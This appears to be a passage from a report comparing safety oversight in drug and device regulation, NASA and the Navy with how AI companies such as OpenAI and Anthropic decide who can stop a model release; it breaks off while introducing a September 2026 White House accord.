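#### Evidence requirements

In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Makary and Vinay Prasad, who succeeded Marks, announced several changes to the evidence the FDA would accept. Some made approval harder. In May 2025, for example, they said the agency would want placebo-controlled trials before approving new Covid-19 boosters for most healthy people under 65. Others made approval easier, such as a route for tailor-made treatments of diseases too rare for an ordinary trial, and a plan to make one main trial, instead of two, the normal standard.

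Changing a regulation requires public consultation, but dropping a policy that a previous commissioner announced in a journal does not. By July 2026 Diamantas was retreating from policies that Makary had announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. Acceptance criteria that change with the commissioner are a serious problem for companies whose phase 3 trials take years.

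#### Refusal letters

The FDA long treated its refusal letters as confidential, at least until it approved the drug, and companies chose what to reveal. In 2015 agency researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA had given, about 14 per cent (Morrison, *An Incomplete Response*, 2026). A patient deciding whether to join another trial of a rejected drug might not have known the agency's main concern.

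In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024, and two months later it promised to release new ones promptly. It suspended the policy in April 2026 after a law firm complained on behalf of an unnamed drug company that the letters disclosed sensitive information. In July it published 14 more. The health department said publication would continue, Fierce Biotech reported. By November the FDA appeared to have paused again, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, had also considered publishing the letters. He later said he didn't because the FDA lacked the staff to black out trade secrets, not because industry objected.

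## Named persons and private bodies that release medicines and medical devices

Approval of a new drug covers the drug's design, but any batch made in the years afterward could be contaminated or too weak. In the European Union, a Qualified Person (QP) therefore has to certify each batch before sale.

*Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's basic law on medicines, sets out the duties of the Qualified Person (QP). The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's manufacturing rules, explains how the QP certifies a batch. Physical barriers or a lock in the stock-control software keep the batch in quarantine until the QP certifies it.

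### Who can be a Qualified Person

A QP normally needs a university degree of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, and two years of practical experience with a licensed manufacturer. The experience must include testing medicines. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, a country may reduce the required experience to one year after a five-year degree and to six months after a six-year one. The QP must also register with the national medicines authority or obtain its approval, depending on the country.

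These rules stop a company from giving the job to a sales manager, but they do less to make the QP independent. A licence holder with the qualifications may even act as QP for his own company.

### What the QP checks

Under Annex 16, the QP must personally ensure that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into a register. The QP is also responsible for 21 other points but may delegate the work on them. These include the source of the ingredients, audits of every factory involved, staff training, test results and any open complaints.

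Most of the QP's knowledge is therefore second-hand. Suppose a factory in India makes an active ingredient, a Portuguese company presses it into tablets and an Irish company packs them. A QP in Portugal signs a statement that the pressing followed the rules, and the Irish QP may rely on it when certifying the finished packs. The Irish QP can also rely on an outside auditor's report about the Indian factory, but must make sure that somebody has assessed and approved the report in writing. If finished tablets come from a country without a recognition agreement with the EU, a laboratory in the EU must normally test them again.

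Boeing's chief engineer also relied on others when he approved the redesign of MCAS, and did not know that it used a single sensor. To guard against this, Annex 16 requires QPs to have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for and continuing assurance that their reliance on the company's quality system is "well founded", but no rule can guarantee that the people below a QP report what they know.

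The certificate carries the QP's name and signature under a statement that every stage of manufacture complied fully with the rules. The register must stay open to government inspectors for at least five years. If the company later has to recall the batch, investigators can see at once who released it.

### A batch that fails a test

Suppose each tablet in a batch should contain 50 milligrams of a drug, and the marketing authorisation allows between 95 and 105 per cent of that amount. The laboratory measures 94.1 per cent.

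The laboratory first checks whether it made a mistake. If an analyst diluted the sample wrongly, the laboratory can document the error, discard the result and test again. Without such an explanation, the result stands. Averaging it with further tests would only hide the failure, even if two more results of 95.3 and 95.6 per cent brought the average to exactly 95.0.

Annex 16 lets a QP accept an unexpected deviation only if the product still meets its registered specifications, so the QP can't certify tablets with 47 milligrams when the minimum is 47.5. The company's managers may well be right if they argue that the difference won't harm anyone, but that doesn't allow the QP to certify the tablets. The company can ask the regulator to widen the specification, but neither its managers nor the QP can widen it themselves.

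Now suppose the tablets pass every test, but a mixer ran for 25 minutes instead of the authorised 20. The QP may certify this batch if an investigation concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. The QP has to judge what counts as "negligible" and defend that judgement when refusing the batch. This gives a manager more room to apply pressure than with the weak tablets, where the QP can point to a number.

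As an exception, the EU lets manufacturers supply a failed batch of some treatments made from living cells, because it may be a patient's only chance. The treating doctor must request the batch, the manufacturer must explain the risks before supplying it, and the authorities must be told. The doctor openly makes the decision, and the Qualified Person (QP) doesn't have to certify that a failed product passed.

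### When management disagrees

A chief executive can't lawfully override a QP who refuses to certify a batch. But Annex 16 doesn't forbid a company with several QPs from asking another one to certify the batch. The other QP would have to consider the same deviation and take on the same responsibility.

The company could also replace the QP. The directive does not protect QPs from dismissal, but it requires the company to inform the authority immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly. An inspector who receives such a notice soon after a disputed batch has reason to ask whether the company replaced the QP because of the dispute.

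Personal liability gives the QP a further reason to refuse. *Directive 2001/83/EC* requires each country to enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allows it to suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin. National law can add fines or prosecution. The British code, RSB's *QP Code of Practice* (2015), also gave QPs a professional duty to decline types of product they lacked the experience to release.

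A QP may lose a job for refusing a batch, but may lose the right to work as a QP anywhere for improperly certifying one. An employer can't make up for that with a bonus, which probably makes it easier for the QP to refuse. It is hard to measure how often this happens because refused batches normally leave no public record.

Liability can also make QPs too cautious, because they can be punished for certifying a batch improperly but not for refusing one needlessly. A QP who rejects a usable batch of a scarce antibiotic faces no penalty, even if patients go without it. FDA officials face a similar imbalance when they decide whether to delay a drug.

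### The new EU medicines law

The EU has just replaced Directive 2001/83/EC. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028.

The EU reform keeps the Qualified Person (QP) but moves the conditions for qualifying into an annex. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, an article for manufacturing specialists, says this change does "not bring a real relief". The QP's job may grow, since Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharmaceutical regulatory update 2026* (2026) lists new responsibilities for QPs among the year's regulatory changes.

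### The American quality unit

In the United States, a federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products. The unit also reviews production records to make sure that any errors have been fully investigated. Its staff need suitable education, training and experience, but no particular degree or government registration.

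The weak tablets would also fail in the United States, where the unit must reject a product that misses its specifications. In 1993 a federal judge ruled that a manufacturer, Barr Laboratories, could not override a failing result by retesting until the product passed or by averaging the result with passing ones.

A department can combine several specialists' knowledge and keep working when one person is ill. But if its head gives in to pressure, nobody below has a separate legal power to withhold the batch. In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline sent Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager, to a factory in Puerto Rico that had mixed different drugs in the same bottles. She urged the company to stop shipments and inform the FDA, but she could only recommend this, and she lost her job the next year. In 2010 the company paid $750 million to settle criminal and civil cases over the factory, and Eckard received about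 $96 million of it as a whistleblower. Her payment may encourage others to report, but it came too late to stop any shipment.

American law places personal liability higher up, on executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president over rats in a food warehouse, although he had not caused the problem. Under the same law, which also covers medicines, an executive who had the power to prevent a violation can be guilty without having intended it. This gives executives a reason to listen to the quality unit, although Park was fined only $250.

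### Notified bodies

Most medical devices in Europe are sold without approval from a public agency. Makers of the lowest-risk devices, such as simple bandages, themselves declare that their products meet the legal requirements. For a riskier device, such as a pacemaker, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Some proposals for AI would similarly license private auditors, called independent verification organisations.

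The maker chooses the notified body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The notified body reviews the design documents and audits the maker's quality system. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lets the maker put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

A notified body's assessors do not work for the maker, unlike the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA. But the maker can take its business to another notified body. In 2012 undercover journalists asked notified bodies about certifying an invented hip implant, modelled on a type that manufacturers had withdrawn as dangerous. At least one was willing to certify it, and a maker needed a certificate from only one. The episode does not show how a typical notified body behaved.

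### The PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women, possibly more, in some 65 countries received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

The documents that TÜV Rheinland reviewed described an implant filled with medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier. But PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so employees had time to hide the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it. The auditors did not examine PIP's business records or test its implants.

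Comparing purchases with sales might have exposed the fraud. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of gel, so if its invoices cover only five, the other 25 must have come from somewhere else.

French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. An EU scientific committee later confirmed the high rupture rate, but found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more harmful than a ruptured implant from another maker.

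In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. It also convicted other managers, including the quality director.

Courts disagreed over what TÜV Rheinland owed the patients. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued it for €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine whether patients could claim damages, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany. French courts issued conflicting rulings for years, until a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

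The European ruling followed the wording of the old device law, but an auditor who looked only at what the maker chose to show was unlikely to find the evidence that would have required the auditor to look further.

### The 2017 device regulation

The EU replaced the old law with Regulation 2017/745, which addresses several of these weaknesses:

| Weakness | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
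| The maker knew when auditors would come | An unannounced audit at least once every five years, in addition to ordinary audits every year |
| Nobody tested the finished product | Tests on a sample of devices during unannounced audits |
| Nobody compared purchases with sales | For the highest-risk devices, a check where appropriate that the quantities of materials match the number of devices |
| Auditors could become too familiar with a maker | A new lead auditor, as a general rule, after three years |
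| A maker could look for a lenient notified body | No simultaneous applications to several notified bodies, which must tell one another when a maker withdraws |
| Authorities supervised notified bodies unevenly | Joint assessments of notified bodies by national and EU experts |

The regulation also borrows from the law on medicines. Each device maker must have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that the company checks its devices before release. The company may not put this person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly, a protection that the 2001 medicines directive did not give QPs.

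Device makers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Stricter rules slowed certification, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because notified bodies could not assess them all in time. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the system, for example by ending the five-year limit on certificates.

### What personal liability and private certification depend on

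PIP's quality director took part in the fraud even though she could have gone to prison for it. The threat of punishment deters people only if they expect to be caught, and for about a decade PIP's managers had little reason to expect that. Liability works better for a QP because inspectors can read the register, QPs want to keep their professional registration, and the specifications usually determine what they may sign. An honest employee can point to this liability when a manager presses for a signature, but it doesn't help if colleagues withhold facts the employee needs.

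Private certification gives a government access to more experts than it employs, and manufacturers pay for them. Reviewing documents and inspecting factories can catch careless manufacturers, but catching dishonest ones takes surprise visits, product tests and access to accounts, all of which annoy the certifier's customers. A notified body has a commercial reason to do these things only if a bad certificate could cost it more than losing a client would, through damages or the loss of its designation. Private certification therefore needs a public authority that checks the certifiers and is willing to close one down.

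## NASA's independent technical authority

No outside regulator has to approve a crewed launch of NASA's own spacecraft. The agency relies on its own staff to object, so it is the closest industrial precedent for a safety committee with a real veto inside an AI company. Since losing two shuttles and their crews, NASA has given some of those staff technical authority. They belong to an engineering chain of command, separate from project management, that is responsible for technical requirements and is the only one that can waive them.

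### The night before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters against hot gas. On several flights the gas had eroded a ring or slipped past it. In July 1985, after one such case, Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on further flights. He then waived it six times in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

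On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had shown the worst leakage. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold rubber to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

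George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said Thiokol's recommendation not to launch appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. This gave Thiokol a veto in practice. Mulloy objected that the company was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He added that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it. The evidence was also mixed. Gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

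Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and half an hour after leaving the call, Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later explained that the company had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues were trying to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the joints would fail in the cold, because five of Challenger's six didn't. The sixth failed, destroying the shuttle 73 seconds after lift-off and killing all seven people on board.

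The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The launch director, Gene Thomas, had not heard about the objection. He testified that he would not have launched if the 53-degree limit had been in his written criteria.

But a written limit might not have ended the argument either. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, pointed out that the motor had supposedly been qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading was absurd, because that much propellant would barely cool even after several hours in air at 100 below zero.

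### Columbia and the waivers

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and punched a hole in its left wing. Hot gas got into the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's requirements did not allow the shuttle's tank to shed foam, yet debris had hit the shuttle on every flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had gradually come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". When a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, managers asked the tank team to find the cause but let the deadline slip past Columbia's launch.

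NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the board there was no undue pressure to meet the deadline. The workforce said there was, and the board found that most of the evidence supported the workforce.

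While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) argues that the engineers therefore had to prove a danger without the images that could have shown it. NASA had also reversed the burden of proof before it lost the Challenger crew in 1986.

The board blamed this largely on the way NASA had organised the shuttle programme. The same managers controlled the schedule, the budget, safety, the technical requirements and the waivers. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, more than three-quarters. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace the part, so a waiver was not necessarily reckless. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

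After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, but the shuttle programme still paid for most of the safety staff who oversaw it. One official held four overlapping safety roles, so he was in effect reviewing his own work.

A task force had suggested in 2002 that an independent safety group should hold one of "three keys" needed for a launch. The board thought this imperfect and recommended a technical engineering authority with much wider powers. The authority would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick, a journalist at FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

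The new authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Both accidents show why this power matters. NASA's reporting system passed anomalies up to senior managers, but the booster team had not classified O-ring erosion as one. Managers also declined to classify the October 2002 foam loss as an anomaly, although they had classified earlier known losses from the same part of the tank as anomalies.

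The board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies rockets for the US Air Force, as evidence that independent checks work. Air Force launches in which it was involved failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The two groups may have flown different rockets and payloads, so verification probably does not explain the whole difference.

### How the authority works today

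NASA first placed the new authority in its chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, according to a task group's findings published by SpaceRef. It later divided the work among three lines. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe this division as the agency's way of carrying out the board's recommendation.

| Line | Head at headquarters | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
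| Engineering | Chief Engineer | Whether the design and the evidence for it are sound |
| Safety and mission assurance | Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Health and medical | Chief Health and Medical Officer | Whether the mission protects the crew's health |

NASA pays its technical authorities separately from the programmes they oversee, so a programme manager can't remove a troublesome engineer by cutting a budget. They still work alongside the programme every day, and each major programme has its own chief engineer with delegated authority.

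Suppose a spacecraft valve must survive 1,000 openings, but engineers have tested it only 800 times and the launch is a month away. The decision goes through four steps:

1. The programme asks for a waiver from the technical authority that owns the requirement. That authority also notifies the level above, because, as NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explain, somebody there may have relied on the 1,000 openings in another calculation.
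2. The engineering authority judges whether the case for flying with 800 is technically sound, and the safety authority judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. If the valve could endanger the astronauts, they or an official who represents them must formally consent to the risk.
4. The programme manager formally accepts the risk.

The manager therefore needs others' agreement to fly, but not to refuse to fly. In 1985, by contrast, Mulloy could impose a constraint and waive it himself.

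Anyone on the team who disagrees with a decision can either accept and support it or file a formal dissent. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the dissenter must consider the matter important enough for higher management to review and must ask for the objection to be recorded. NASA (2020), a memo to the agency's senior officials, changed the name from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent". The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, then present the case to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal again, ultimately to NASA's administrator. An engineer in Boisjoly's position could now take an objection to higher management even if the managers below wanted to contain it.

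The administrator, who answers to the president and Congress for NASA's schedule and budget, can still override the technical authority. The veto is therefore a strong check on programme managers but a weak one on the administrator.

An agency can also relax a standard without granting a waiver. According to a critique of NASA's recovery from Columbia, also published by SpaceRef, once NASA had publicly committed to a target, it tended to relax the standard rather than admit that it had missed the target, and mandatory requirements became "goals".

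### Bringing Starliner home empty

Boeing's Starliner capsule took off on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a test flight of 8 to 14 days. Several thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and it lost some of its ability to manoeuvre before the crew regained control and docked. Engineers spent the summer testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground. Boeing said it was confident that Starliner could bring the astronauts home, but in August NASA decided to return the capsule without them. They came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

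NASA's engineers could not predict well enough how the thrusters would behave, and that was enough reason to refuse. NASA did not ask them to prove that the thrusters would fail. Similar uncertainty should have been enough reason for Thiokol's engineers to refuse in 1986.

The empty capsule landed safely in September, but one landing is weak evidence that NASA had been too cautious. If the chance of losing the crew had been one in 20, the capsule would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20. Central Florida Public Media (2026) reported that, as of February 2026, NASA still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures.

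Refusing was also easier than it had been in 1986, because another company had a spacecraft that could bring the astronauts home.

An investigation NASA published in February 2026 was much more critical of the agency's conduct. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said it had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. At times NASA put the aim ahead of technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. The investigators also called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant", Michigan Public (2026) reported. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, Isaacman wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

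He also declared the flight a Type A mishap, the same class as Challenger and Columbia (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). Nobody had been hurt. The declaration came 20 months after the thrusters failed.

The investigators found gaps in the tests that should have qualified Starliner for flight, yet NASA had put a crew on it. All three technical authorities existed at the time. The August decision suggests that they, or the managers who listened to them, could resist pressure once thrusters had visibly failed. They were less effective before the launch, when the main warning sign was a lack of test evidence.

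### Flying Artemis II with a known heat-shield problem

NASA's Orion capsule has a heat shield about five metres across, made of Avcoat, a material that chars away gradually during re-entry. When Orion returned from the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, inspectors found more than 100 places where chunks of charred material had broken off. Engineers were considering a new design or a different path through the atmosphere, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024).

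Investigators eventually found that gas trapped inside the Avcoat had damaged the Artemis I heat shield. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then descended. While it was higher up, the outside of the shield cooled enough to stop charring normally, but heat inside the material kept producing gas. The gas couldn't escape, so the pressure cracked the charred layer. An outside review team agreed with this explanation. In December 2024 NASA announced that Artemis II would use the shield already attached to its capsule but return on a path that gave the gas less opportunity to build up.

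NASA knew the shield had not behaved as expected and accepted this with a crew on board, which is uncomfortably similar to how it handled the problems with O-rings and foam. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields, argued publicly that the agency did not understand the cracking well enough. NASA could answer that this time it had investigated the problem for two years, found a cause, changed the flight to reduce the risk and explained its decision in public. Before Columbia, managers had launched two more shuttles without finding out why the foam came off.

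Four astronauts flew around the Moon and splashed down on 10 April 2026, after what *‘It’s 13 minutes of things that have to go right’* (Gioino, 2026) called the most dangerous part of their journey. After a first inspection, NASA said the heat shield "performed as expected, with no unusual conditions identified" (Gizmodo, *So How Did Artemis 2’s Heat Shield Hold Up?*). NASA (2026) reported minimal loss of charred material and planned a more detailed examination.

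The result supports NASA's explanation of the cracking, which predicted the lower damage that inspectors found on the new path. It is much weaker evidence about whether the risk was acceptable beforehand, because the shuttle also returned safely from most of the flights on which it lost foam.

### The Navy's SUBSAFE programme

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took part of its model from the US Navy. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 men on board, probably after a pipe burst and let in seawater. Two months later the Navy created a certification programme called SUBSAFE. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, the officer in charge of its technical requirements, described the programme to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

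SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and letting it surface if water gets in. It covers the hull, the pipes exposed to sea pressure and the systems needed to recover from flooding, but not weapons or most other hazards. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine Miami and damaged it so badly that the Navy scrapped it, but that was not a failure of SUBSAFE.

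Within this area, the Navy accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that can be verified from a measurement, test or observation. For example, it accepts a joint's inspection record but not an experienced welder's assurance that the joint is sound. If the shipyard loses the record, it must reinspect the joint or otherwise resolve the gap with the technical authority, even if everyone believes the weld is good.

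The Navy divides decision-making power among three parties. The programme manager controls cost and schedule, but may choose only options that the technical authority finds acceptable. A separate safety and quality organisation checks that the shipyard and the programme have complied. A manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs both other parties to agree.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, and that submarine did not have SUBSAFE certification. Many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines, so the years from 1945 to 1963 are a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines in that time, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs, better training and a smaller fleet must explain some of the improvement, but losing no certified submarine in more than 60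 years is still impressive.

NASA would find it hard to copy the Navy's approach. The Navy builds many similar submarines and can write requirements they can meet, so it grants few waivers. The shuttle could not meet many of its own requirements, and transferring 3,233 waivers to an independent engineer would not have made the parts safer. A technical authority can enforce a standard much more easily if refusing a waiver leads to a repair than if it would ground the whole fleet.

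SUBSAFE's evidence can also be false. For about three decades Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on more than 240 batches of steel for submarine hulls. A colleague noticed suspicious figures in 2017, and a court sentenced her to two and a half years in prison in 2022. No submarine is known to have failed because of the steel, but the Navy had to spend more on monitoring and maintaining the affected vessels.

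## Who can stop a model release inside AI companies

At the leading American AI companies, executives decide whether to release a model. Only OpenAI has a body outside management, a committee of its non-profit parent, with a standing power to block a release. Anthropic has trustees with no financial interest in the company, but executives need the trustees' approval in only one kind of case.

### Release procedures at five companies

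Each company has published rules for models that might cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. These are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Companies revise these rules often, so the table gives the date of each version.

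| Company | Version | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, with agreements of October 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one kind of case |
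| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Staff who prepare a safety case | An internal governance body | Nobody named |
| Meta | February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| xAI | August 2025 | Employees responsible for particular risks | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Google DeepMind's rule resembles a real approval requirement, although everyone on the internal body that gives the approval works for Google. A model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds is not generally released until that body finds its safety case adequate. The 2025 version applies the same rule to large-scale internal use of some models that could speed up AI research.

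At Meta, a leadership team can ask for more tests, demand better safeguards or approve the release, but Meta's framework doesn't identify the team's members. At xAI, now part of SpaceX, it is unclear whose refusal, if anyone's, would hold up a launch.

A company's board of directors can overrule its executives, if only by replacing them. This check is weaker where an executive controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could remove directors who blocked a release.

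### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. In September the board removed him from the committee and gave it authority to delay a launch, though the board could still revoke that authority.

In October 2025, OpenAI accepted conditions so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, would not object to its becoming a more conventional company with shareholders. Under these conditions, OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys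 general do not review models, but they could take action if OpenAI ignored the committee or abolished it.

The committee's formal veto is strong because it can refuse a model that has met all the rules, whereas the FAA must issue a type certificate to a manufacturer that meets its requirements.

The agreements don't require OpenAI's safety committee to approve each release, so a model goes ahead if the committee does nothing. The members are part-time directors who learn about a model mainly from the people who want to launch it, much as the FAA learned about MCAS from Boeing. They also have some commercial interest, because the foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, and a delay that hurts OpenAI's value also shrinks the foundation's assets. Only the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has to stay off the company's board.

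Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to wait until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. This shows that the company can stop a launch at a late stage, but is weak evidence about the committee's power, because executives can stop a launch too.

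### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Internal experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. The policy's July version was the fifth of the year, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

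The officer is the nearest equivalent in AI to a Qualified Person. Read literally, the policy requires both the officer and the chief executive to approve a release, so the officer could block one by withholding approval. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two. No law requires the officer to have particular qualifications, or requires Anthropic to notify an authority when it replaces the officer. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees how the company carries it out and proposes changes to it, so the same person helps write the standard and judges whether a model meets it.

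In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, its Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder can probably oppose a chief executive more easily than a junior employee could, but Kaplan also stands to gain a great deal from a successful launch.

#### The trustees' veto

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the least to gain financially of anyone at the company. Anthropic's original description of the Trust, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, says that the arrangements should insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic and that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

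At Anthropic, the trustees and the board normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve it only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. Suppose a new model could help a terrorist, but two rivals already sell models that are just as helpful. The executives would need approval from the trustees and the board to release it on the grounds that withholding it would protect almost nobody. If they argued instead that the model's safeguards were good enough, they could approve it alone. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role.

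Their approval also covers only the risk report, not the launch. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so a model can reach customers between reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, but the policy doesn't require the trustees to approve that analysis.

Outside reviewers come in even later and can't delay a release. Anthropic must have an outside review only if the trustees ask for one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers get the report within a week of the trustees and have 30 days to comment. They may publish their disagreements. The Trust must approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pick friendly ones.

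#### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, would have given the officer more support. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay a model powerful enough to automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models can make strong safety cases that Anthropic cannot yet match.

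The argument about competitors may be right, but it weakens the position of anyone inside the company who wants to refuse a release. Anthropic's officer now has to win an argument about what other companies will do, while a Qualified Person can point to a failed test.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. The White House called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It has four steps, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in detail:

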